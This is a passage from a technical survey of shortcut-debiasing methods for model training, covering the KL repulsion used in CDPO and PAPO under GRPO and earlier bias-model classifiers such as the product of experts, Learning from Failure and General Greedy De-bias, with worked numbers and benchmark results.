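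### Three responses to one question

The table compares three responses to a bias-aligned question. One picks the right option by describing the video, another picks it by reasoning about the physics, and the last is nonsense. To keep the numbers simple, each response is one token long. The surprise column is −log π_bias, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the last two columns give the score of a policy that always produces that response.

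| Response | Reward | Bias model's probability | Surprise | Score at b = 0.01 | Score at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.002 | 1.022 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.016 | 1.161 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0.000006 | 12 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

At a weight of 0.01, reasoning earns the highest total, as intended. At 0.1, nonsense earns 1.2 from surprise alone, which exceeds both the reward for a right answer and the total for reasoning. Nonsense overtakes reasoning at a weight of about 0.096. Twelve nats is realistic for gibberish because, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token chosen uniformly at random has an average surprise of at least 11.9 nats under any model.

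The entropy penalty lowers the score of a policy that alternates evenly between the two right answers. At weight 0.1 the policy scores 1.022, while the scores for each answer alone average 1.092. The penalty also affects which kind of nonsense scores well. A policy that output random tokens would lose about 1.19, nearly the whole bonus, while one that had memorised a single strange token would lose nothing.

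Wu and colleagues trained a model at weight 0.1, and its benchmark scores show that it didn't produce nonsense. Real training can harm a policy less than the table suggests, for at least two reasons.

One protection is that GRPO standardises the rewards. This makes the gap between a right and a wrong answer 1 divided by the group's standard deviation, which is always at least 2. If seven responses out of eight are right and the other is nonsense, the gap is about 3.0, while at weight 0.1 the repulsive term gives the nonsense response an advantage of only about 1.0 for being more surprising than reasoning. Vojnovic and Yun describe the same effect for attraction, where standardising multiplies the effective KL weight by the standard deviation of the rewards. The protection disappears when all eight responses earn the same reward, because only the repulsive term is left.

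The other reason is that the policy learns only from responses it samples. A model that starts out fluent almost never samples a token to which it assigns a log-probability of −12 nats, let alone a whole response made of such tokens. A 500-step run may therefore never reach the policy that maximizes the objective, which is reassuring, but a longer run might.

### Averaging over tokens or adding them up

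Real responses have many tokens, and a weight that is safe if the repulsive term averages over them may be far too large if it adds them up. CDPO averages, so a hundred tokens of nonsense at 12 nats each count as 12 nats, and the table still applies. The KL divergence between whole responses would add them up to 1,200 nats. The nonsense would then earn 12 at weight 0.01 and 1.2 at 0.001, the weight in VideoThinker's supplement, and longer nonsense would earn more.

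The averaged form has a different weakness, which Yao and colleagues identify in ordinary GRPO. An early token affects what the model writes later, and hence the later KL terms. When the code adds the KL term separately at each token, as GRPO does, the gradient ignores this influence. With attraction of weight b, the exact gradient charges token i for its own log-ratio and for all those after it:

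$$-b\sum_{j\ge i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{ref}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Repulsion changes the minus sign to a plus and replaces the reference model with the bias model. Suppose a response begins with "Without the cube" and then works out the cylinder's path. The bias model might assign a slightly low probability to "Without" and very low probabilities to the later steps. An exact gradient would credit "Without" for leading to those steps, but the per-token term credits it only for its own slightly low probability. This repulsion therefore acts mostly on the wording at each position and much less on the choice of approach, which CDPO is meant to change.

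Restoring the missing terms isn't an obvious improvement, because adding up the later log-ratios brings back the enormous bonus for long nonsense. This correction didn't always help under attraction either. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the correction raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0% with the usual per-token penalty to 45.2%, but a 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.2% with it and 50.9% without it. The placement of the KL penalty also mattered, as all three models collapsed when the researchers subtracted it from the reward before standardising.

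### Adding an anchor

A natural way to tame repulsion is to keep GRPO's attraction to a reference model as well. With attraction of weight a and repulsion of weight b, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-a\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})+b\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{bias})$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R+a\log\pi_{ref}-b\log\pi_{bias}\big]+(a-b)\,H(\pi)$$

If a is greater than b, entropy now earns a bonus, and there is a smooth best policy:

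$$\pi^*(y)\propto\exp\left(\frac{R(y)+a\log\pi_{ref}(y)-b\log\pi_{bias}(y)}{a-b}\right)$$

If a equals b, the entropy term vanishes and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. If a is smaller than b, the objective is convex again. CDPO has no anchor, so a is zero and any repulsion makes its objective convex.

The formula is easier to read in another form:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{R(y)/(a-b)}\left(\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)}{\pi_{bias}(y)}\right)^{b/(a-b)}$$

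Apart from the last factor, this is the best policy under ordinary attraction of weight a − b. The last factor favours responses that are less likely under the bias model than under the reference model. Nonsense that is equally unlikely under both models gets a factor of 1, so this factor does not increase its weight.

Suppose the reference model gives the description 60% of the time and the reasoning 40%, and gives the nonsense the same low probability as the bias model does. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the best policy gives the description 36% of the time and the reasoning 64%, whereas attraction alone would leave the split at 60 to 40. The nonsense has a probability below one in a billion, although without the anchor it was the best output at this repulsion weight.

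Narrowing the margin between the weights to a = 0.11 and b = 0.1 raises the exponent on the last factor from 1 to 10, and the best policy then reasons more than 99.9% of the time. That seems desirable in this example, but the same exponent would amplify any accidental difference between the two models just as strongly. An anchor also protects only against responses that are unlikely under the reference model. If training the bias model had accidentally lowered the log-probability of a nonsense response from −12 to −30 nats, that response would receive 0.1 × 30 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.6 at the original weights, which is uncomfortably close to the reward for a right answer.

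### When the shortcut gives the right answer

On a bias-aligned question, the repulsive term works against the reward. To see how strongly, ignore the working and let q be the policy's probability of giving the right answer. If the bias model gives it 98% of the time, the slope of the repulsive term with respect to q is

$$b\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}\right]$$

At q = 0.8 and b = 0.01 this is about −0.025, while the slope of the expected reward is +1, so the reward far outweighs the repulsive term whenever it is present. But at q = 0.95, about 66% of groups of eight contain only right answers, and in those groups the only force on the answer is the repulsive term's weak push towards the wrong one. Most of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions are bias-aligned, so the two terms usually conflict.

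The formula is also awkward because the direction of the repulsion depends on whether the policy is right more or less often than the bias model. Once q passes 0.98, the slope becomes positive and repulsion makes the right answer even more likely. On a bias-conflicting question where the bias model is right 5% of the time, repulsion helps a policy that is right more often than that and harms one that is right less often. A policy that rarely reaches the right answer could need the reward to outweigh the repulsion.

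The KL divergence between two models' complete responses is the divergence between their working plus the average divergence between their answers given the same working. On a bias-aligned question, pushing the working apart is useful, but pushing the answers apart is harmful. Leaving the answer tokens out of the repulsive term would remove the harmful push fairly cleanly and keep the useful one. CDPO's formula includes every token, but the answer's share of the average is small because it is usually only a few tokens in a much longer response.

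### The gradient of the usual estimator

So far, the algebra has assumed an exact KL divergence. GRPO's usual per-token estimate has a gradient that belongs to a different divergence. With r = π_bias/π_θ, the estimate is r − log r − 1. Since the bias model is frozen, only π_θ changes, which gives

$$\nabla r=-r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla(-\log r)=\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

$$\nabla(r-\log r-1)=(1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

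Averaging this over tokens that the policy samples itself gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-r)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{bias}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla D_{KL}(\pi_{bias}\|\pi_\theta)$$

The part without r drops out because probabilities always add up to 1. So the estimate has the right average value for D_KL(π_θ‖π_bias), but its gradient is that of the divergence with the two models swapped. Yao and colleagues and Vojnovic and Yun both derive this for attraction to a reference model. (Vojnovic and Yun call the swapped version the "reverse" KL, and Yao and colleagues call it the "forward" KL, so it is safer to write out the order.)

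The difference is large under repulsion. Suppose that, after some training, the policy describes 10% of the time, reasons 89% and produces nonsense 1%, with the bias model unchanged. The numbers below show how strongly repulsion encourages or discourages each sampled response, before multiplying by b.

| Response | Exact KL: log(π_θ/π_bias) | Usual estimator: 1 − r |
|---|---|---|
| Description | −2.08 | −7.00 |
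| Reasoning | 1.49 | 0.78 |
| Nonsense | 7.40 | 1.00 |

The exact gradient encourages nonsense about five times as strongly as reasoning. The estimator's encouragement is at most 1, however improbable a response is under the bias model, so the estimator encourages nonsense only slightly more than reasoning.

For the same reason, the estimator can spread probability out when the exact objective would concentrate it. Both start by taking probability away from responses that the bias model rates as likely. With the exact KL, the push toward an alternative grows as the policy produces it more often, so a small early lead widens until one response dominates. The estimator pushes about equally toward all the alternatives that the bias model rates as unlikely, so it does little to move any one of them ahead. A policy trained this way could collapse into incoherent variety, producing many different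 responses, some of them nonsense, instead of endlessly repeating one.

The estimator is also unstable when the policy's probability for a description is far below the bias model's. If the policy's probability falls to 0.001 while the bias model's stays at 0.8, r is 800 and the coefficient is −799. At weight 0.01 that amounts to about −8, whereas the largest standardised reward possible in a group of eight right-or-wrong answers is about 2.6. Such a sample is rare, but it would dominate the update. In all the other batches, the repulsive term would mildly encourage whatever the policy wrote, right or wrong. These effects cancel on average, but a batch of eight responses is too small for them to cancel reliably. They also extend beyond shortcuts. The bias model favours ordinary grammar too, and if the policy uses a good word less often than the bias model does, the term pushes it to use the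 word even less.

Other estimators behave differently. Yao and colleagues compare several, and their results for attraction carry over to repulsion with the direction reversed:

| Estimate at each token | Average gradient on the policy's own samples | Effect when maximised |
|---|---|---|
| log(π_θ/π_bias) | Zero | No repulsion on average, only noise |
| ½[log(π_θ/π_bias)]² | That of D_KL(π_θ‖π_bias) | The push in CDPO's formula, one token at a time |
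| r − log r − 1 | That of D_KL(π_bias‖π_θ) | A push off whatever the bias model favours |

The training library verl offers a variant that reports the value of the last estimator but uses the gradient of the middle one. Vojnovic and Yun suggest multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, which also restores the gradient of the intended KL. Restoring that gradient makes sense for an anchor, but with a repulsive term it would again push the policy toward nonsense without limit.

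It isn't clear which of these CDPO uses. Wu and colleagues write an exact KL in their formula, and their paper, supplement and model card don't specify an estimator. A program adapted from ordinary GRPO code would most likely have kept r − log r − 1. If CDPO did, the convex objective in the paper poorly describes what happened in training, and the estimator's limit on encouragement would be one more reason the run at weight 0.1 survived. Anyone reproducing the method should settle this before tuning the weight.

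In every version that produces a push, the average push is zero where the policy and the model it avoids are identical. When Wu and colleagues repelled the policy from the untrained base model, which was also its starting point, repulsion had no direction of its own at first and could only amplify changes already made by the reward and chance. Repulsion from the bias model has a direction from the first step, roughly the opposite of what the bias model's training did. This difference may partly explain why repulsion from the base model did so much worse on CLEVRER.

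### Keeping the push within limits

The simplest safeguards are a small weight and a short run. In the three-response example, CDPO's weight of 0.01 is about a tenth of the weight at which nonsense wins, and 500 steps leave the policy little time to drift. Clipping gives limited protection because the repulsive term lies outside the clipped part of the objective and can keep changing the policy after the reward term has stopped doing so. Training has collapsed in practice with PAPO, a method that repels a policy from how it behaves without the image.

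The direction of the KL term that anchors a policy to a reference model matters, as does its weight. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue for D_KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which heavily penalises a policy for abandoning anything the reference model does often. They report that models trained with the opposite direction, or with no KL term, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method samples responses from the reference model in advance, on questions it already answers reliably, and trains the new policy to keep them likely. It uses no KL term on harder questions. Combined with repulsion, this method would avoid keeping the reference model in memory alongside the policy and the bias model.

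But if the recipe is copied directly, the stored responses might preserve the shortcut, because many of the questions a model answers reliably on a dataset like CLEVRER can be answered from a description of the video. It would be better to take the responses from other tasks, or from bias-conflicting questions that the model gets right.

Another option is to cap the repulsive term, so that the reward for distance stops growing once the policy is far enough away. With a cap of 2 nats in the three-response example at weight 0.1, nonsense earns 0.2 and reasoning still scores 1.161. A cap that is too low would stop the push before the policy had moved away from the shortcut.

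One can also replace the KL with a divergence that has a maximum. Li and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence as an anchor. It averages the KL distances from each of two distributions to their midpoint and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. As a repulsive term at weight 0.1, it could add at most 0.07 to any response's score, so a policy that always produced nonsense would score 0.07 and one that always reasoned would score about 1.04. The bound removes the incentive for nonsense, but the objective would still be convex, so it would still favour giving a single response every time.

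*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), a method for making language models forget selected material, limits the push in a different way. For an unwanted response y, it minimises

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right)^{\tau}\right)$$

where τ is a positive constant. The loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient is ∇log π_θ(y) multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y)^\tau}{\pi_\theta(y)^\tau+\pi_{ref}(y)^\tau}$$

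This factor is 1 when the policy and the reference model assign the response the same probability. With τ = 0.1, it falls to 0.24 when the response's log-probability is 20 nats below the reference model's. By contrast, the usual GRPO estimator with its sign flipped pushes harder on a response as it becomes rarer. To use the forgetting loss against a shortcut, one would take the unwanted responses from the bias model, preferably on bias-conflicting questions, where its answers are wrong and the loss would not push the policy away from right ones.

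## Earlier classifiers trained against a biased classifier

The bias model comes from work on text and image classifiers, mostly between 2019 and 2021. Researchers used the biased classifier only to decide how much the primary model should learn from each example. Training did not reward the primary model for disagreeing with the biased classifier, so there was no risk of pushing the two apart without limit.

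Much of this work concerns natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it, so counting shared words is an effective shortcut. In HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses don't follow. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".

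### Multiplying the two models' predictions

Two groups proposed almost the same method in 2019. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* presents it as a *product of experts*, an older way of combining models. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, describe it as training the primary model on whatever the biased classifier leaves unexplained. It has four steps:

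1. Train a bias model on features that reveal the shortcut, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, and freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities for each label, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the primary model to make this combined prediction more accurate.
4. Discard the bias model and use the primary model alone.

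If p is the primary model's probability for a label and b is the bias model's, the combined prediction for label k is

$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}$$

Training raises log p̂_y, where y is the correct label. The derivative of log p̂_y with respect to the primary model's raw score for y is 1 − p̂_y, which is the error signal that the primary model learns from.

Suppose there are two labels and the primary model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the bias model gives the right label 0.95, as on a bias-aligned example, the combined probability is (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95, and the error signal is 0.05. If the bias model gives the right label 0.05, as on a bias-conflicting example, the combined probability is 0.05 and the error signal is 0.95, which is 19 times as large. Without the bias model, the signal would be 0.5 in both cases.

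He and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary training plus an extra term, −log Σ p_k b_k, which grows as the two models' predictions overlap less. On its own, that term would be a form of repulsion. But when the bias model is certain of the right label, the term exactly cancels the ordinary gradient, and the primary model learns nothing from the example. The term can't do more than cancel the gradient, because 1 − p̂_y is never negative, so training never pushes the primary model away from the right label, however strongly the bias model favours it.

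Training with the product can still accidentally teach a primary model to disagree with the bias model. In one experiment in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, each hypothesis began with a number that usually indicated the label and ended with a second number that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model received only the first number. When the second number marked the first as unreliable, the primary model learned to cancel the bias model's contribution to the product. On these examples, the primary model used alone gave the label indicated by the first number an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it one third.

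A variant called the *learned mixin* fixes this by letting the primary model decide how much to trust the bias model on each example:

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big)$$

Here softmax turns scores into probabilities, and g(x) is a learned nonnegative weight. In the experiment, g fell to almost zero when the first number was unreliable and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Accuracy on test data with random numbers was 63.2% with ordinary training, 71.9% with the plain product and 75.8% with the learned mixin. Training on data without the shortcut gave 78.9%.

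The learned mixin can fail if the primary model learns the shortcut and sets g to zero everywhere, which brings back ordinary training. A variant discourages this by penalising the bias model's part of the product when it is too even across the labels.

### Weighting examples by the biased model's loss

The product of experts needs someone to choose features that reveal the shortcut. In 2020, Nam and colleagues proposed Learning from Failure, which instead relies on networks learning easy patterns first. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit scored only 50.3% once colour no longer matched, but a network trained to name the colour scored almost 100%. The first network relied on colour because colour is easier to learn than shape. The method should therefore work only when the shortcut is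 easier to learn than the skill.

Nam and colleagues train both networks at once. The biased network minimises

$$\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

where p_y is its probability for the right label. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary one multiplied by p_y^q. At q = 0.7, for example, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example on which the network gives the right label 0.9, and 0.20 for one on which it gives 0.1. The network therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy, and the shortcut it learned early becomes stronger.

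The primary network uses the ordinary loss, −log p_y, but each example has the weight

$$W=\frac{\text{biased network's loss}}{\text{biased network's loss}+\text{primary network's loss}}$$

Suppose again that the primary network gives the right label a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.693. If the biased network gives the right label 0.95 on a bias-aligned example, its loss is 0.051 and the example's weight is 0.051/(0.051 + 0.693) ≈ 0.07. If the biased network gives the right label 0.05 on a bias-conflicting example, its loss is 2.996 and the weight is 2.996/(2.996 + 0.693) ≈ 0.81.

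Debiasing raised accuracy on digits with unrelated colours from 50.3% to 74.0% when 99% of the training digits were bias-aligned, and from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% were. The special loss was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with the ordinary loss, it learned something about the digits as well as the colours, and the primary network scored 49.9%, no better than without debiasing. A bias model that only partly follows the shortcut can therefore be useless, which makes it more concerning that Wu and colleagues never report how closely theirs followed it.

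### A method described as disagreement

General Greedy De-bias, which Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, sounds much more like repulsion. They justify it with an objective that adds the divergence between the two models to the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is nearly the two-stage recipe. But the loss they actually minimise is

$$-\log p_y-\lambda\Big(-\sum_j \hat\sigma_j\log p_j\Big)$$

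where σ̂ is the bias model's prediction with every label except the right one set to zero. Only the right label is left in the sum, so the loss simplifies to

$$-(1-\lambda\sigma_y)\log p_y$$

where σ_y is the bias model's probability for the right label. This is the ordinary loss with a weight on each example. At λ = 1, the weight is the same as in a simple baseline from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, one minus the bias model's probability for the right label. Zeroing the other labels removes the part of the term that would have penalised agreement with the bias model's wrong answers. It also keeps the weight from going below zero.

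The table shows each method's error signal when the primary model gives the right label a probability of 0.5. The last row shows the effect of a KL repulsion term of weight β without any reward for right answers.

| Method | Bias model gives right label 0.95 | Bias model gives right label 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product of experts | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Learning from Failure | 0.03 | 0.41 |
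| General Greedy De-bias, λ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| KL repulsion alone | −0.74β | +0.74β |

Repulsion differs from the earlier methods mainly in its minus sign. It rewards the primary model for disagreeing with the bias model even on examples the bias model gets right, while the earlier methods only reduce how much the primary model learns from those examples.

The earlier methods can't teach the skill on bias-aligned examples, because a classifier that reaches the right label through the shortcut gets the same small error signal as one that uses the skill. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* acknowledges that this effectively shrinks the training set, and suggests that an ideal method would make the model solve these examples without the shortcut. CDPO attempts something like this by applying repulsion to the written reasoning as well as the answer.

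The earlier methods also need some bias-conflicting examples. He and colleagues added a phrase to each hypothesis that revealed the label in a chosen share of the training examples and was random in the test set. When the share was 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the debiased models never lost more than about five. At 100%, every method could only guess, because a perfect bias model leaves the primary model with no error signal. Repulsion would still provide a training signal in that case, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the model the skill.

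### Gains on broken shortcuts and losses on ordinary data

These methods usually improve accuracy on data where the shortcut fails and reduce it on ordinary data, where the shortcut helps. The table's first three rows come from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* and the last two from Han and colleagues. BERT is a widely used language model, and SQuAD is a reading test whose adversarial version adds misleading sentences to the passages. The SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the right answer (F1), and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

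| Test and method | Shortcut broken: before | After | Ordinary data: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS and MNLI, BERT, product of experts | 62.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| HANS and MNLI, BERT, simple weighting | 62.4 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| SQuAD, learned mixin with penalty | 42.5 | 51.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| Digits, 99.9% matched to background colour, λ = 1 | 17.4 | 70.8 | 99.8 | 86.8 |
| Same digits, λ rising from 0 to 1 | 17.4 | 70.7 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

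The last two rows suggest that the timing of the penalty matters. Han and colleagues found that applying it at full strength from the start kept the primary model from learning enough from bias-aligned examples. Raising λ gradually lets the model learn from all the data first, and in this case that removed nearly all of the drop in accuracy on ordinary data while barely reducing accuracy elsewhere. The trade-off was worse when colour matched the digit 99.5% of the time, with the gradual version scoring 84.9% on digits with unrelated colours, compared with 91.8% for the full-strength one.

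VQA-CP tests the same trade-off on questions about pictures. It rearranges an existing dataset so that the usual answers differ between training and testing. For questions beginning "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The bias model in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* receives only the question type. The plain product barely improved on ordinary training (39.9% against 39.2%), but the learned mixin reached 48.7%. Adding the penalty raised this to 52.1%, but its strength was chosen on the test set, as it was for SQuAD, so the results with the penalty are probably somewhat too high.

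He and colleagues report much larger gains on HANS, measured by F1 score on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. A bias model built from word-overlap features raised BERT's score from 7.8 to 70.9 on pairs that share words in a different order. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, but the accuracy of a weaker model that doesn't use word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. Deleting the examples that the bias model got right reduced BERT's accuracy much further, to 51.7%.

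One of their results is hard to explain as the removal of the targeted shortcut. Another bias model saw only the hypothesis, so it couldn't tell how many words the two sentences shared. Training against it still raised BERT's score on the reordered pairs to 79.8, higher than training against the bias model designed to capture word overlap. It did less well on the other two kinds of pairs in HANS, and with the two weaker classifiers.

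Chance may explain part of this. When Mendelson and Belinkov trained ordinary BERT models with five random seeds, accuracy on the corresponding HANS pairs averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. With that much variation, gaps of nine points between single runs are weak evidence of a real difference, though the rise from 7.8% is harder to attribute to chance.

### A later method that repels features

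Later researchers kept the biased classifier but tried to extract the shortcut from it more reliably. Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023), in *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, start with an ordinary classifier's mistakes. If most 3s in the training data are yellow, the classifier's internal features for a yellow 5 will resemble those of the 3s. After each pass through the data, Nahon and colleagues compute a centre for each class by averaging the features of the examples it classifies correctly. They measure how far each misclassified example lies from the boundary of its correct class. When the average distance peaks, they assume the shortcut is at its strongest and use the wrong predictions to identify the bias-conflicting examples.

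A new classifier then gives those examples more weight, which Nahon and colleagues compare to an attractive force towards the right class. They add a term, which they call a repulsive force, that removes from the features information about which wrong class had attracted each example. This moves the yellow 5 away from the centre of the 3s.

This is closer to repulsion than anything in the methods above, but it contributed less than the weighting. On digits whose colours matched 99% of the time, ordinary training scored 88.4% on a test with unrelated colours. Weighting raised this to 95.5%, and also removing information about the shortcut from all examples raised it to 97.2%. Applying the removal only to bias-conflicting examples gave 97.7%, so weighting accounts for 7.1 of the 9.3 points gained. Nahon and colleagues restrict the repulsion because a bias-aligned example is attracted to its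 correct class, and repulsion would push it away. CDPO has the same conflict on most CLEVRER questions. The restriction added only half a point, about the size of the variation between runs.

The older methods look weaker in this later comparison. With colours matched 99.9% of the time, Nahon and colleagues report accuracies of 11.2% for ordinary training, 12.1% for the learned mixin and 15.3% for Learning from Failure. Their own method averaged 58.7%, but with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. On photographs from nine broad classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, ordinary training scored 94.0%, Learning from Failure 91.2% and the learned mixin 79.2%. Both older methods also did worse than ordinary training on a set of photographs chosen to be difficult.

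### The shortcut can remain inside the model

A debiased classifier may stop using a shortcut in its answers without losing the information that the shortcut relies on. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this by training simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, on the internal representations of BERT models. One probe predicted whether all the words of a hypothesis appeared in its premise. They scored each probe by *compression*, which is higher when the information is easier to extract.

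For this probe on MNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before it had learned the task, 3.2 after ordinary training, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after various kinds of debiasing. On the relevant HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, the debiased models' accuracies were between 53.2% and 75.3%, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training. The debiased models therefore relied less on the shortcut, but it was easier to find inside them. One of the methods multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b_y)^γ, and compression also rose as Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ to strengthen the debiasing.

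On SNLI, a similar dataset, two debiased models were exceptions. They did better on HANS than the ordinary model, but the word-overlap information was harder to extract from them. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, robustness and compression correlated positively in six and negatively in one. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so the general trend is less certain than the results on MNLI.

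The finding isn't necessarily a problem, since a model may need to detect that two sentences share all their words in order to check the word order carefully. The product of experts may even encourage such detection, because a primary model that can predict the bias model's output can correct for it. But the finding does mean that a difference in outputs, which is all CDPO's repulsive term measures, is poor evidence that the shortcut is gone from the model's internal workings.

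### Similar gains from irrelevant training signals

A method can also raise accuracy on a test like VQA-CP for reasons unrelated to its design. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) showed this for HINT and SCR, which train a model to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant to the question. Neither method uses a bias model. The paper compared the intended training with versions that pointed the model to irrelevant or random parts.

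| Parts of the picture used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

Ordinary training scored 40.1%, so the gain of eight or nine points didn't depend on the model's looking in the right place. The different versions also tended to get the same questions right, with an overlap of about 90%.

Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the methods worked by making the model fit its training data less well, so that it lost what it had learned about which answers were common. They tested this with an extra loss that trained the model to give every possible answer, right or wrong, a score of zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 78.0%, and on the original dataset, where the usual answers don't change, accuracy on new questions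 fell from 64.4% to 62.6%.

That 48.9% is slightly higher than the 48.7% that *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* reported for the learned mixin on the same benchmark with the same type of model. The learned mixin may still work as intended, since its weight g was high mainly where the bias model was likely to be right. But its VQA-CP score alone can't show that, because a loss with no information about the shortcut does just as well. Control experiments with a deliberately wrong signal are more informative. VideoThinker ran one that used repulsion from a model not trained on the shortcut, and most of the gain on CLEVRER remained.

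## Repulsion from a model that cannot see the evidence

VideoThinker's bias model took hours to train. When the shortcut is to guess from the question's words without using the picture, covering the picture is a quicker way to get a bias model. The same network then has to rely mostly on the text, and training can push its normal behaviour away from its behaviour with the picture covered. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 do this. They differ from the two-stage recipe because they don't train a bias model, but four of them put the repulsive term inside GRPO or a close variant, as VideoThinker does. The five methods also come with some of the controls that VideoThinker lacks.

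### PAPO and its gains

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and examined 200 of its wrong answers on four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and logic. They attributed 67% to errors of perception, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were faulty inferences, arithmetic errors, and answers that contradicted the model's working. They blame GRPO's reward, which gives the model no incentive to base its response on the picture. That is plausible, but the count doesn't show that the model was guessing from the text, because a model that attaches x to the wrong side may have looked at the picture and misread it.

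Their method, PAPO, makes a second copy of each training picture and blacks out a random 60% of its patches. The model writes its responses with the full picture. The program then computes how likely the same model would have been to write the same tokens with the masked one. The objective is GRPO's, including its attraction to the reference model, plus

$$\gamma\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{mask})-\eta_1 H(\pi_\theta)-\eta_2 H(\pi_{mask})$$

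where γ is the repulsion weight and the two entropy penalties are optional. Suppose a response reads "The radius is 7, so the area is 49π". The model can't predict the 7 well without seeing the picture, but it can predict most of the rest from the words already written. Repulsion therefore acts mainly on the 7.

Wang and colleagues trained on 38,800 questions and tested on eight benchmarks. They also added the term to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the attraction to the reference model and resamples until a group contains both right and wrong answers. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

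| Model and algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Gain in points | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 2.0 | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 2.9 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 2.5 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 2.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 8.2 | 17.5% |

The 17.5% is misleading because the DAPO model it refers to collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues trained that model with an entropy penalty but no repulsion, it reached 62.3%, so repulsion and the second entropy penalty together account for only about 0.9 of the 8.2 points.

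About 60% of the 7B model's gain over GRPO comes from one benchmark, which asks the model to count objects in computer-generated scenes. Its score there rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. But the DAPO model scored 90.1% on the same benchmark without repulsion, despite its collapse, so there are other ways to get this improvement.

The most useful control removes the attraction to the reference model from GRPO and changes nothing else. This alone raised the 3B model from 47.9% to 50.2% and the 7B model from 58.8% to 61.3%, which is about as much as repulsion added when the attraction was in place. Adding repulsion and both entropy penalties on top brought the 3B model to 53.2% and the 7B model to 61.5%. That leaves a gain of 3.0 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one. (Wang and colleagues report 11.2% and 4.0% for this experiment, but those figures compare against GRPO with the attraction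 still in place.)

PAPO's control makes it more credible that part of VideoThinker's gain comes from dropping GRPO's restraint. However, two or three points on these benchmarks is far less than the 14.2 points VideoThinker gained on CLEVRER.

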